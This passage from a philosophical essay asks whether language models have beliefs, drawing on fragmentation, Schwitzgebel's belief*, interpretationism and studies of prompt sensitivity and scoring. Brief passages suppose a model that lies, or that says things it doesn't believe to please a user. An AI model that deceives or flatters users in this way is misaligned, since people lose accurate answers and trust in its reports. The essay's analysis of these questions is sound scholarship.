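Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever answer arguments from failure more generally in *Going Whole Hog* (2025). They start from the observation that models answer questions, and argue that answering a question is a sign of knowledge and that knowledge implies belief. In their view, invented facts and errors of reasoning don't cancel this evidence, because people make similar mistakes and still have beliefs. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a believer must be reliable, but it does less to show that a model has a particular belief. If someone gives two different answers about the Velm Bridge, human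 fallibility doesn't make it more likely that they have a settled view of it.

### Whether only a believer can be incoherent

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, ask when incoherence is a fault. They call a toaster *arational* rather than irrational, because norms of rationality don't apply to it. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because those norms apply to her and she fails to meet them. So anyone who accuses a model of irrational incoherence presupposes that it has states to which norms of coherence apply, and beliefs are the obvious candidates.

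A sceptic can point out that two of the model's answers contradict each other, as two pages of a badly edited encyclopedia might, without accepting that anything believes either of them. It would therefore beg the question to argue that only a believer can be incoherent, and that a sceptic who calls the model incoherent has already admitted that it is a believer.

Hofweber and colleagues start instead from the idea that a false belief is defective, whereas there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining that you are the head chef of a French restaurant. Pretraining adjusts a model's internal states so that they help to predict text, and a false representation can fulfil that function. Hofweber and colleagues infer that a model with only pretraining generally has no beliefs, even if its states represent the world. Posttraining can change this if it rewards truthful answers, since the internal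 states then acquire the further function of being true. Two contradictory states cannot both fulfil that function, so Hofweber and colleagues conclude that incoherence is a real fault in such a model.

Hofweber and colleagues avoid circularity by deriving the norm of coherence from the way the model was trained, without assuming that its answers express beliefs. But they do assume, without argument, that the model's internal states represent the world, which some sceptics deny. Training can also aim at true beliefs without producing them, just as a school can try to teach a pupil French and fail. At most, their argument shows that a model trained for truthfulness is the kind of system that could have beliefs, and that contradictions among any beliefs it had would be failures.

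Hofweber and colleagues also suggest that a model may contradict itself because it has correctly learned its pretraining text, which contradicts itself too. Such an inconsistency would be neither a slip nor a sign that the model has no beliefs. If the model also has truthfulness as a goal, we can't easily tell whether an inconsistency comes from that goal or from the goal of matching its training text. They propose to find out by training models on text whose degree of incoherence researchers control. In a related experiment they summarize, the model's internal probabilities appeared to track how incoherent the training text was. They take this mostly as evidence that norms of rationality have some effect on the model, although a model that simply reproduces the statistics of its text might show the same result.

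Their method of measuring belief is less helpful to someone who thinks a model expresses its beliefs badly. They calculate credence from the probabilities of "yes" and "no" words, the kind of method that Keeling and Street criticize. They call the result *revealed* belief and accept that the method would fail for a model that lies. It would also fail for a model with a belief that the question doesn't bring out. Anyone who says such a model still has the belief needs other evidence.

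### Norby's objection

In *Against fragmentation*, Norby doubts that fragments explain anything. His example is a man called Magellan, whose beliefs about two streets conflict in the same way as Lewis's did. One might explain Magellan's behaviour by a law that if you believe something, you will act as if it is true whenever the fragment containing that belief is active. But as far as Norby can see, a fragment is active only in the sense that the beliefs in it are guiding your behaviour. The law then amounts to the claim that when you are disposed to act as if something is true, you are disposed to act as if it is true.

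A fragmentationist could avoid this by discovering what activates each fragment, such as being on a train. Norby replies that those discoveries would be the whole explanation, so we could drop the fragments. He also doesn't think fragments match the divisions psychologists have found in memory. A picture of an octopus may activate your beliefs about octopuses but not your beliefs about spiders, even though you keep both in the same system for memories of animals. If the two sets conflicted, you could behave just as Magellan does, and the boundary between fragments would fall within a single psychological system.

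Norby argues that acting as if a proposition is true in some circumstances isn't enough for believing it, because people who merely go along with something do that too. You might refer to a thief as "the man with the gold tooth" to keep a conversation moving, while knowing that his tooth isn't gold. Language models do this constantly. A model told to write a story in which Karl Aas designed the Velm Bridge will write as though he did, and we shouldn't conclude that a fragment of it believes this.

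Wolfgang Schwarz finds the approach more promising than one of its rivals but still calls it a crude simplification. Elga and Rayo would concede that their rows don't describe a psychological mechanism. They would add that credences, as decision theorists often use them, don't either, and that both can still reveal patterns in behaviour. But that reply works only if there is a pattern that we could have failed to find. Egan accepts this when he writes that there must be something a subject could do that would make the fragmented interpretation inappropriate. Norby's objection therefore succeeds against anyone who specifies the fragments after seeing the answers, but it is much weaker if they have to be specified beforehand.

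### A test with invented numbers

Suppose researchers want to know why the imaginary model sometimes credits Moe with the Velm Bridge and sometimes credits Aas. They write two kinds of question. Quiz questions ask directly, as in "Which engineer designed the Velm Bridge, Moe or Aas?" Advice questions require the model to use the information: "A museum wants a statue of the Velm Bridge's designer. Should it commission one of Moe or one of Aas?" The researchers write 100 wordings of each kind and ask each question twice, swapping the order of the names the second time. The table gives invented figures for the percentage of answers that favour Moe, the correct engineer, under three hypotheses.

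| Hypothesis | Quiz, Moe named first | Quiz, Aas named first | Advice, Moe named first | Advice, Aas named first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One belief with noise in its expression | 81% | 79% | 80% | 82% |
| Two fragments | 96% | 95% | 7% | 9% |
| No belief, only a preference for the first name | 93% | 8% | 91% | 10% |

If the model has one belief and noise sometimes spoils its answer, the error rate should be about the same in every column. Small differences can arise by chance. With 100 questions in each column and a true rate of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 4 percentage points, so two given columns will differ by more than 11 points by chance in only about one in twenty experiments. A much larger gap would refute the hypothesis of uniform noise.

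Similar averages don't confirm that every answer has an independent 80% chance of being right. The model might get 80 wordings right every time and 20 wrong every time, in which case the wording would decide the answer. To check, the researchers should sample repeatedly from each wording at a temperature above zero. If every answer did have an independent 80% chance of being right, it would be practically impossible for a wording to produce twenty wrong answers in a row.

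If advice questions are noisier than quiz questions, that could explain a drop in correct answers from 80% to 60%, but not why a model chooses Aas in more than 90% of advice questions. With two options, noise that merely scrambles the answers can't push the rate of correct answers below the 50% expected from guessing. Either the model has a contrary belief that advice questions call up, or something systematically reverses its answers. Researchers could test this by asking advice questions about other bridges. If the model reverses those answers too, the advice format distorts its expression of whatever it believes. If it goes wrong only about the Velm Bridge, fragmentation is the better explanation.

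If a model's beliefs are fragmented, its answers should be stable within each kind of question but differ between kinds. To meet Norby's objection, researchers must define the kinds before they see the results, and then test new wordings. If the answers to new advice questions were split evenly between Moe and Aas, this proposal about the fragments would fail. Researchers could save it by dividing the kinds further, for example by separating advice about statues from advice about museums, but with enough divisions the fragments would become a list of the model's answers.

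Information in one fragment should also combine with other information. If the model relies on Aas when it gives advice, it should recommend searching Aas's papers for the original drawings and date the bridge to his working life. A list of which words trigger which name would give no reason to expect this. If the same pattern appeared when no one had asked the model to suppose anything, that would also help distinguish a fragment from a supposition the model is merely going along with. Norby might still say that this doesn't capture what makes a state a belief, but fragments would at least help us predict the model's answers.

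If the model has no belief about the bridge, its answers should depend on some feature of the wording unrelated to who designed the bridge, in this case the order of the names. If the model keeps naming Moe wherever he appears in that order, this version of the hypothesis is false. The sceptic could propose another feature, such as how often "Moe" occurs near "bridge" in the training text, but would have to say in advance which answers that feature favours.

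Name order could also influence a model that does have a belief. If the model chose Moe in 95% of questions that named him first and 70% of those that named him second, the order would affect its answers without determining them. That result would fit a single belief combined with a bias in how the model expresses it. On Bendaña and Mandelbaum's theory, irrelevant features of a situation can determine which memory store a person uses, so name order might also affect which store a model uses. To rule out this explanation, the researchers could ask about a bridge they have just made up. If the model still chose the first name, its preference wouldn't depend on stored information about bridges.

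Even consistent answers would not prove that the model held one belief throughout. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) studies a version of twenty questions in which the model secretly chooses a target and a user tries to guess it. The model's choice can drift, say from a dolphin to a porpoise, while all its answers remain true of both. The paper therefore tracks which target the model favours from turn to turn, as well as whether its answers conflict.

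## The case that belief is a matter of degree

The arguments so far have mostly assumed that a model either has a given belief or lacks it. Many ordinary descriptions of people don't work like that. A man who talks all evening among friends but hardly speaks at work is neither clearly an extravert nor clearly not one, and nobody expects a brain scan to settle the question. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, Eric Schwitzgebel argues that beliefs have the same structure as personality traits. If he is right, a model that answers inconsistently may be partway between believing and not believing, with no further fact about whether it has the belief.

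### The profile of a believer

Schwitzgebel's example is the belief that plaid dungarees are hideous. Someone who believes this will say so if asked, refuse to wear a pair, feel revolted at the sight of them and think less of the taste of a friend who buys some. Such dispositions can be behavioural (tendencies to speak and act), cognitive (tendencies to draw conclusions or form intentions) or phenomenal (tendencies to have conscious experiences, such as surprise). Together they make up the belief's dispositional profile. Having the belief means having that profile robustly, across a wide variety of situations.

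The dispositions hold only if nothing interferes. A believer might keep quiet in front of a friend who is proud of her new dungarees, or even wear a pair to put off an unwanted suitor. A paralysed person can still have a belief without being able to act on it, because the paralysis excuses the missing behaviour.

Schwitzgebel calls his view superficialism because it makes belief depend on facts near the surface, not on brain states or low-level mental architecture. He asks us to imagine that Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous, while Jordan acts, thinks and feels just as she does but has a very different internal architecture. If we insisted that Jordan only "schmelieves" it, we would soon want a third word for what the two have in common. That word would be more useful than the other two, since we usually ask what people believe to learn what they will do, feel and infer. He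 concludes that "believe" already had the third word's meaning, or should have.

On Schwitzgebel's account, a person can be in between believing something and not believing it. Suppose that a swimming pool starts closing on Mondays. Ana reads the notice, tells her sister and decides to swim on Tuesdays. The next Monday she packs her towel anyway and is halfway to the pool before she remembers. As she walks, does she believe that the pool is closed? She would say so if her sister rang and asked, but she is walking towards it. A representationalist might say that she has the belief stored and isn't using it. Schwitzgebel holds that the belief could consist only in what Ana is disposed to say, do, infer and feel. If those dispositions are mixed, answering either "yes" or "no" is misleading.

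Partly believing something is different from being unsure of it. Someone who is 50% confident that the pool is open has all the dispositions of an unsure person, such as saying that she doesn't know and calling ahead before she goes. A model that flatly asserts a claim under half of the wordings and flatly denies it under the other half doesn't behave this way, so averaging its answers to get 50% would misdescribe it as unsure.

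### Belief with an asterisk

Conscious experience is such a large part of the profile that, for Schwitzgebel, a system without any could at best be an in-between believer, however steady its answers. He wants to be able to discuss language models without first settling whether they are conscious, so he introduces the word "belief*", which keeps the behavioural dispositions and those cognitive ones that we can define in terms of behaviour. Roughly, a model believes* a proposition if:

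1. It consistently affirms the proposition when someone asks about it directly.
2. It frequently affirms the proposition when it is relevant to something else the model is writing.
3. It rarely denies the proposition, professes ignorance of it, or denies what plainly follows from it and the model's other beliefs*.
4. When the proposition and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to what it is about to write, it commonly states that conclusion, or enters a state that makes it easier to state later.
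5. These dispositions are fairly stable unless the model receives new evidence against the proposition.

Words such as "frequently" and "rarely" are imprecise, and Schwitzgebel considers this an advantage, because our concepts of personality traits and human beliefs are imprecise too.

Three of the four findings count directly against particular conditions. Prompt sensitivity counts against the first and the last. A model that affirms a statement and its negation fails the third. The reversal curse mostly affects the third and fourth, since "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise" follows from what GPT-4 says about Cruise's mother. But a conflict between a probe and the model's output doesn't directly violate any of the conditions, because a hidden state matters to belief* only through the outputs it leads to. If a model calls a statement true in every test, a probe that classifies the statement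 as false has at most found something that might affect the model's answers in untested situations.

In 2023 Schwitzgebel tried out the idea on GPT-4. He asked which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The answers varied too much for him to say that the model believed* it was cobalt, which is correct, or iron or technetium. GPT-4 was more consistent about the capital of France. It contradicted him when he suggested Nice, and it used the fact that Paris is the capital when it recommended places to a traveller who wanted to avoid the capital.

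Schwitzgebel returned to the periodic table in March 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered the question correctly only some of the time. One reply first answered iron, explaining that the element two to the right of manganese has atomic number 27, "which is iron". It then listed iron as 26 and cobalt as 27, and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel thought it was probably not right to ascribe beliefs* to the models of the time on matters like this, though they were already very stable on widely shared common knowledge.

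Newer models have replaced both of these, and the best of them probably no longer struggle with a school chemistry question. The tests are out of date, so we can learn little from them about where today's models are inconsistent. Finding that out would require asking about more obscure facts, in many wordings, and checking what each model infers from its answers.

Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, turned part of this approach into a measurement. They gave models sets of three statements, such as "Birds have wings", "A blackbird is a bird" and "Blackbirds have wings". Among the sets where a model answered yes to the first two, they measured coherence as the percentage where it also answered yes to the third. They reported this alongside accuracy. Of the models they tested, all now old, Claude Instant 1.2 was the most accurate and the most coherent,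 but they found no clear trend overall.

A coherence score is informative only alongside the accuracy score, because a model that said yes to everything would be perfectly coherent. Ward and colleagues also measured how much scores varied between samples. Because they set the temperature to zero and kept one fixed response to each question, the variation came from which questions were in the sample. A model could do well on both measures and still change its answers when someone rephrased the questions.

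### What a contradiction costs an interpretation

Interpretationists have a different reason for treating belief as a matter of degree. Daniel Dennett pointed out that we can often predict a chess computer's next move by supposing that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, even if we know nothing about its program. He called this taking the intentional stance, and held that a system we can predict well enough in this way really has beliefs and desires. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, stress that interpretationists care about the overall pattern in the system's behaviour.

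Goldstein and Levinstein explain that, on this view, we have to attribute beliefs and desires together. A system's desires are the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. Suppose that a traveller wants to see the French capital and a model sends her to Paris. If the model wants to help her, we should say that it believes Paris is the capital. If it wants to mislead her, the same answer suggests that it believes the capital is somewhere else. We can't tell which from a single answer, so an interpreter has to look for the combination of beliefs and desires that makes sense of many answers.

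On this view, inconsistency weakens the case for ascribing a belief because it makes the model's answers harder to predict from that belief. Suppose an observer predicts a model's answers to 100 yes-or-no questions that depend on what the capital of France is. She assumes the model believes it is Paris and is trying to answer truthfully, and she gets 96 predictions right. The other four answers count against her interpretation, but she would do much worse without it. If she got only 55 right, she could do almost as well by tossing a coin. And if someone else could predict 80 of the answers just from the order of the words, word order would explain them better than the belief does. Each contradiction weakens the case for the belief, but there is no particular number of contradictions at which the model stops being a believer.

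DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, objects that this approach ascribes too many mental states to artificial systems. We can predict that a thermostat will turn on the heating by supposing that it wants the room warm and believes it is cold. An interpretationist can reply that we don't need to suppose this, because we can predict the thermostat just as well with a simple rule about temperature, whereas no simple rule predicts how a chatbot will advise a traveller. But that reply shows only that the chatbot is harder to predict without talk of beliefs. Someone who thinks belief requires consciousness, or a particular kind of internal state, will still find the standard too low.

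### Representing a fact and acting on it

A model could meet some of the requirements for belief but not others, which is roughly how Goldstein and Levinstein read the evidence. They ask whether models have internal states that represent the world and whether they have stable dispositions to act. They consider the evidence for representation strong, because models' internal states carry information and affect their outputs, and some mirror the structure of what they represent, such as the relations between colours.

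They also cite evidence that models can do more than repeat memorized examples. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the Othello model was trained only on games that began with three of them. It played games that began with the fourth just as well. Another model, trained on modular addition (the kind of arithmetic used on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2), at first got every training example right but did badly on new sums. After much more training, it learned a general method and could do the new sums too. Each model learned one narrow task, so the results show that such networks can go beyond memorization, but not that GPT-4 did so with facts about celebrities' families.

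Goldstein and Levinstein find the evidence on dispositions to act inconclusive. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to divide some money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A version of ChatGPT tended to make higher offers as the proposer if it had already played the responder, which looks like strategy. Coding agents, which are models that can edit files and run programs, now break a large goal into steps, test their work and revise it when something fails. A natural explanation is that the agent wants to finish the task and has beliefs about the code. But the user sets the agent's goal, each session starts without memories of earlier ones, and training may have produced only shallow tendencies that vary with the prompt.

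Goldstein and Levinstein think that instability is potentially the most serious threat to the claim that models have beliefs and desires. They suggest that each conversation might create a separate agent with its own beliefs, but that can't explain why Claude 3.7 Sonnet said iron and then cobalt in a single reply. They also suggest that a model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes say things it doesn't believe to achieve it. This is plausible when a user has hinted at the answer they want, but Schwitzgebel's question about manganese contained no such hint. In this case, it is simpler to say that the model had only part of the profile of someone who believes that the answer is cobalt.

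### Other words for what models have

If a model has only part of what makes up a belief, people need a way to say so. They could keep the word "know" and choose a definition that suits the case. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro et al., 2024) compares philosophers' definitions of knowledge and suggests how to test models against the most relevant ones. It also reports a survey that asked 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists which definitions they preferred and whether models can really be said to know things. These are separate questions, because someone can accept a definition and doubt that any model satisfies it.

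How much the four findings matter depends on how we define knowledge. If knowledge is simply true belief, a model that is in between believing and not believing a truth is also in between knowing and not knowing it. If knowledge also requires a reliable process, false answers after a rewording or an added "not" count more heavily against it, because they are evidence that the process is unreliable. A failure to reverse a fact counts less if the model only says that it doesn't know. On a looser definition, a model might know a fact if having the information helps it make enough correct predictions. The model could then know the fact despite all four findings, as long as the information was still useful. None of these definitions settles what a model knows when a probe and an output conflict, since we first have to decide which of the two shows what the model believes.

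In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers describes language models as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. A system quasi-believes something if we can interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, and it may or may not also have beliefs in the full sense.

Chalmers treats the quasi-agent as a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, so conflicting answers in two conversations come from different quasi-agents. Within a conversation, failures to handle rewording, reversal or negation count against a quasi-belief only to the extent that they make the behaviour harder to interpret. A conflict with a probe of the model's internal states does not count against it, because the definition of quasi-belief concerns only behaviour.

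The prefix "quasi-" may apply too easily. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, notes that one could say ELIZA, a simple 1960s chatbot that turned people's statements into questions, had a quasi-desire to know more about those people. He thinks we will eventually have to determine whether a model has a belief or only a quasi-belief. For some purposes we can put this off. If a model consistently acts as though a bridge is unsafe but tells a driver that it is safe, the driver needs a warning either way. But adding the prefix doesn't settle how good an interpretation has to be, which is the point in dispute when a model's answers conflict.

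### Whether any evidence could count against the view

A critic might complain that no result could disprove the view that belief comes in degrees, because its defenders can say that a model believes something when it answers well and believes it a little when it answers badly.

The complaint is fair if the defender says only "in between." Telling Ana's sister that Ana half believes the pool is closed won't help her predict where Ana will be on Monday. It would help to say that Ana gives the right answer when asked but forgets it when following her usual routine. A defender should say which parts of the profile a model has before testing it further, just as a defender of fragmentation has to specify the fragments in advance.

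The view can also give a negative answer, as when Schwitzgebel denied that the models he tested had beliefs* about cobalt. The greater danger is his advice that an ascription need only be good enough for the purpose at hand, because someone who chooses the purpose after seeing the results can always find one for which the model did well enough. But if a hospital decides beforehand that a nursing robot knows where the pills are only if it goes to the right drawer at least 99 times in 100, 90 successes out of 100 would count firmly against saying that it knows. That would settle whether the hospital should rely on the robot, although a philosopher could still ask whether the robot half believes the pills are there.

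### Losing the asterisk

Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk in speech because it will be easier to say that a nursing robot "thinks" the pills are in the second drawer, especially when explaining why it is looking there after someone has secretly moved them. After a while this may seem like the literal meaning of the word, and asking whether the robot *really* believes may seem like a philosopher's quibble. He considers this change in the language forgivable, though people who care about consciousness would need other words to discuss it.

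Dropping the asterisk could still mislead people about what a model will do. Someone who hears that GPT-4 knows who Tom Cruise's mother is will expect it to recognize her name. Keeping the asterisk wouldn't prevent that expectation, because belief* also requires a model to draw obvious conclusions. A speaker who says "believes*" when a model meets only the first condition has already misused the word, and dropping the asterisk makes the mistake harder to notice. The prefix "quasi-" is harder to overlook, but it also leaves unclear which parts of the pattern are missing. If a particular failure matters to the listener, mentioning it is better than relying on a qualified word.

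## Whether answers that change with wording are real contradictions

All of these interpretations assume that the model's answers are inconsistent, which is sometimes false. A researcher may mark a correct answer wrong because of how the model phrased it. The software may draw a different token by chance, which could have happened even if the question had stayed the same. Or two conflicting answers may come from two different believers, neither of which has contradicted itself. How much we can learn about belief from prompt sensitivity depends on how much of it remains after we exclude these cases.

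### Measuring agreement between wordings

Researchers measure paraphrase consistency by asking a model the same question in several wordings and calculating the share of answer pairs that match. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, did this with sentences that ended in a blank. A model that completes "Homeland premiered on" should name the same television network when it completes "Homeland originally aired on". Five wordings give ten pairs of answers. If four answers are "Showtime" and the other is "NBC", six of the ten pairs match, and the consistency is 60%.

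Two different answers don't always conflict. Greece borders both Albania and Bulgaria, so a model that names Albania once and Bulgaria another time has made no mistake. Elazar and colleagues therefore measured consistency only for relations with a single right answer, and they measured accuracy separately. A simple program that always gave the most common answer for each relation was perfectly consistent and right 23% of the time, but nobody would say it believed anything.

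Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change. Suppose a model answers 100 questions under wording A and again under wording B, with these invented results:

| Result | Number of questions |
|---|---|
| Right under both wordings | 50 |
| Right under A only | 10 |
| Right under B only | 10 |
| Wrong under both, with the same answer | 25 |
| Wrong under both, with different answers | 5 |

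The model scored 60% under each wording, but 25 of its 100 answers changed. Twenty changed between right and wrong, ten in each direction, so the score stayed the same. The other five changed from one wrong answer to another, which a researcher would miss by recording only whether each answer was right. The model got 70 questions right under at least one wording but only 50 under both.

### The early results

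The first models tested this way did badly. BERT-large, which predates ChatGPT, correctly answered 48% of Elazar and colleagues' questions in their original wording. Its answers to two wordings of the same question agreed only 61% of the time, and it answered correctly under every wording for fewer than 30% of the facts.

Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021), in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, treated paraphrase consistency as one sign of belief. They asked small models pairs of questions such as "Player Ali Kanaan plays for what team?" and "What team is Ali Kanaan associated with?" The answers agreed for 69.5% of pairs on one dataset and 25.8% on another. They concluded that the models had belief-like qualities to a limited extent. The lower figure probably exaggerates the inconsistency, because some questions in that dataset have several right answers. A model that gave two different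 answers when asked which award the chemist Mary Good had won would count as inconsistent even if she had won both.

Hase and colleagues also found that answers were more consistent when the model was right. On the first dataset, 91.8% of pairs agreed when the model's answer to the main question was correct, and 61.4% when it was wrong. We would expect roughly this pattern if the models had stable information about some facts and were guessing about others.

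Sclar and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, changed only the formatting of prompts that contained a few solved examples. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. Larger models, more examples and training to follow instructions did not remove the effect. A format that suited one model often didn't suit another, so it was hard to tell which model was better.

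### When the scoring is at fault

A swing of 76 points is suspicious because a change of layout seems unlikely to remove that much information from a model. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) suspected that scoring caused much of the reported sensitivity. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, using twelve templates that changed the instructions and the answer format but not the content of the questions.

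Researchers often score multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the prompt, instead of letting it write an answer. The most probable option counts as its choice. This is called log-likelihood scoring. For open questions, they often use a program that looks for an answer in a particular form. If the program looks for "B" and the model writes "the second option", the model gets no credit. Another prompt template might lead the same model to write "B", which would raise its score even though its answer meant the same thing.

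Hua and colleagues compared these methods with a judge, a second language model that decided whether each response meant the same as the correct answer. On a set of science questions, log-likelihood scoring gave Gemma-2, an open model from Google, an accuracy between 25% and 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The judge made little difference on a mathematics benchmark, where the usual scoring program already recognized equivalent expressions. This supports their explanation, since better scoring should help only where the original scoring was too rigid. Scoring may also have contributed to the 76-point difference for LLaMA-2-13B, but they tested newer models, so their results don't show how much.

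A lenient judge could make answers look more consistent than they are. To check this, Hua and colleagues had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all twelve templates. For 73% of the questions, people gave all twelve answers the same verdict. For the other 27%, at least one template changed whether the answer was right. The researchers had turned off random sampling, so it did not cause these differences.

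### When the answer changes by chance

If the software samples at random, a model can give different answers to the same prompt, so different answers to two wordings are not by themselves evidence that the wording mattered. Researchers also need to know how often the model's answers differ when the prompt stays the same.

For a yes-or-no question, the comparison is simple. Let p be the probability that the model says yes under one wording, and q the probability that it says yes under another. Then

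disagreement between the wordings = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)

average disagreement within a wording = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)

and the difference between these is (p − q)². If p and q are both 0.8, answers to the two wordings will disagree 32% of the time, but so will two answers to either wording alone. If p is 0.8 and q is 0.3, the answers will disagree 62% of the time. Chance accounts for 37 of those points and the wording for 25.

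Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw but makes small changes in probability near 50% look like reversals. Suppose a change in wording lowers the probability of yes from 51% to 49%. At temperature zero, the model will always answer yes to the first wording and no to the second, even though its probabilities have hardly moved. A person who is almost undecided and has to give a one-word answer may also be swayed by the wording. It would be odd to say that she holds conflicting beliefs, because she has barely formed a view on the question.

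Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, included a baseline for chance in their method. A language model asked to paraphrase a question might change its meaning, so they kept the question as it was and added an irrelevant sentence before it. For example, they put a sentence about many tourists visiting an ancient castle before an arithmetic problem about visitors to Buckingham Palace. They sampled 30 answers to the original prompt and 30 to prompts with added sentences, then measured how much the distribution of answers changed.

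Across 16 models and six benchmarks, answers that changed less were more likely to be right. For arithmetic word problems, a right answer scored as more stable than a wrong one about 92% of the time, compared with 86% for a method that repeated the original prompt and checked whether the answers agreed. The stability score did much worse on high-school statistics, at 60%, and Wu and colleagues found that models gave the same wrong answer to some of those questions whatever the context. A stable answer is therefore some evidence that the model has information on the subject, but it may only reflect a stable misconception.

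### When the wording really matters

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tried to rule out both bad paraphrases and chance. They tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics problems. A language model wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original or failed either of two automatic checks of meaning. People then reviewed about 1,250 of the remaining pairs and judged that 92–98% had the same meaning. The models answered without random sampling.

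Average accuracy across the wordings was usually within five points of accuracy on the original questions. But Faghih and colleagues also calculated a mismatch rate, or how often the result for the original wording differed from the most common result across all the wordings. It reached 23% for the smallest models. One of them had that rate on a set of questions about popular misconceptions, even though its overall score did not change. GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released in April 2025, had a mismatch rate of 14% on obscure factual questions and 3% on school arithmetic. Larger models and models that reasoned at length before answering were more consistent, so the newest systems may do better than any of the 13 models tested.

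Some of these mismatches are not contradictions. Faghih and colleagues sorted responses to factual questions into correct, incorrect and not attempted. Qwen-3 1.7B, a small model, got only about 1% of the obscure questions right but had a mismatch rate of 22%, so nearly all of its mismatches must have been between a wrong answer and no answer. Guessing in response to one wording and not answering another is not a contradiction. The sorting also hides some contradictions, because two different wrong answers both count as incorrect.

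The results for mathematics are harder to dismiss, because when a model gives the right sum under one wording and a wrong one under another, the two answers can't both be true.

When models got a question wrong in its original form, they often got at least one rewording right. Counting a question as correct if the model got any wording right raised some scores by 30 points. Faghih and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model has the knowledge but doesn't retrieve it reliably, which would support the view that its beliefs are divided or badly expressed. But guessing can have the same effect. A model that guesses at random among five answers, independently for each wording, has a 74% chance of getting at least one of six wordings right.

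They also had models paraphrase a question before answering it, hoping to recover the missing knowledge. Six of seven models gave more right answers, but some did so mostly by guessing more often. GPT-3.5's right answers rose from 9% to 12%, while its wrong answers rose from 40% to 68%. The result for GPT-4.1 is better evidence that paraphrasing recovers knowledge, because its right answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% and its wrong answers rose by only 0.2 points.

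### How both studies can be right

Hua and colleagues concluded that models are more robust than people had thought, while Faghih and colleagues concluded that models are less stable than their scores suggest. Their results conflict less than their conclusions do, because both found that wording has little effect on a model's overall score when the scoring is good. They also changed different parts of the prompt. Hua and colleagues mostly varied the instructions around a question, while Faghih and colleagues rewrote the question itself.

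Hua and colleagues also found instability in individual questions, with the verdict changing for 27% of the questions that people marked. The test was demanding because a question passed only if its verdict stayed the same across twelve templates. If every question were equally vulnerable, each template would need to leave the usual verdict unchanged about 97% of the time for 73% of questions to pass. A single change of template therefore seems to matter rarely, but this doesn't show that a model's answer to any given question is secure.

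Agreement about correctness can also overstate how stable the answers were. The highest figure, 88%, was for GPT-4.1-mini on the obscure factual questions. Faghih and colleagues found that this model got only about 16% of a sample of such questions right, so in most cases of agreement, all twelve answers were probably wrong. A model could name a different wrong person each time and still be counted as consistent. Overall accuracy may be enough for choosing between models, but a belief is about a particular matter, so we need to know whether the model kept giving the same answer to each question.

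### Calling answers prompt-sensitive

Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, propose a way to report these results without deciding what a model knows. They estimate how often two randomly chosen equivalent prompts lead to the same answer, and call the answer prompt-agnostic if the rate is at least 80% and prompt-sensitive if it is lower. If nine of ten prompts led to the same answer, it would just qualify as prompt-agnostic, because 36 of the 45 pairs of prompts would agree. If eight led to one answer and two to another, only 29 pairs would agree, and the answer would be prompt-sensitive.

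Prompt-agnostic answers can be right or wrong. Ganesh and colleagues group all prompt-sensitive answers as "randomness", even those that are right under the standard prompt. A user who relies on one of those right answers is lucky, since an equivalent prompt could have produced a false one. This point resembles the earlier argument that a true belief isn't knowledge if it could easily have been false, but it doesn't assume that the model has a belief.

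Ganesh and colleagues use the term prompt multiplicity for cases where equivalent prompts lead to different answers to individual questions, typically with little change in the overall score. Llama2-13B-Chat got about 35% of a set of medical questions right, and its score varied by less than half a point when the researchers shuffled the order of the options. Yet shuffling changed its choice on about 60% of the questions. Llama3-8B-Instruct had almost the same accuracy, but its choice changed on only 31%. Both percentages could be too high, because the researchers identified each choice from the probabilities the model assigned to the options, much like the log-likelihood scoring that Hua and colleagues criticize.

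When a model's answer changes with the prompt, "prompt-sensitive" describes it better than "known" or "unknown", because the change is what the researchers observed. But the label is not very informative unless they also report which prompts they tried. An answer that stays the same for every order of the options might still change when someone rewords the question.

### One believer or several

A firm yes under one wording and a firm no under another are a contradiction only if the same believer gave both answers. *Language Models as Agent Models* shows how a single model could express the beliefs of several believers. Jacob Andreas trained a model on an imaginary encyclopedia written by three types of author, who were not identified in the text. A probe of the model's hidden state at the fifth token of a document could still identify which type the model was imitating with 98% accuracy.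 When Andreas set the initial hidden state to the average for one type, the model wrote what that type believed 89% of the time.

Andreas uses this to criticize Hase and colleagues' search for a model's beliefs. If people who disagree wrote the training text, he argues, we have no reason to expect the model as a whole to believe any particular proposition, and only the authors it imitates in a given context have beliefs. A change of wording could then change the answer by suggesting a different author. For example, the model might imitate one author when a question is phrased as in an exam and another when the same question is phrased as on a conspiracy forum.

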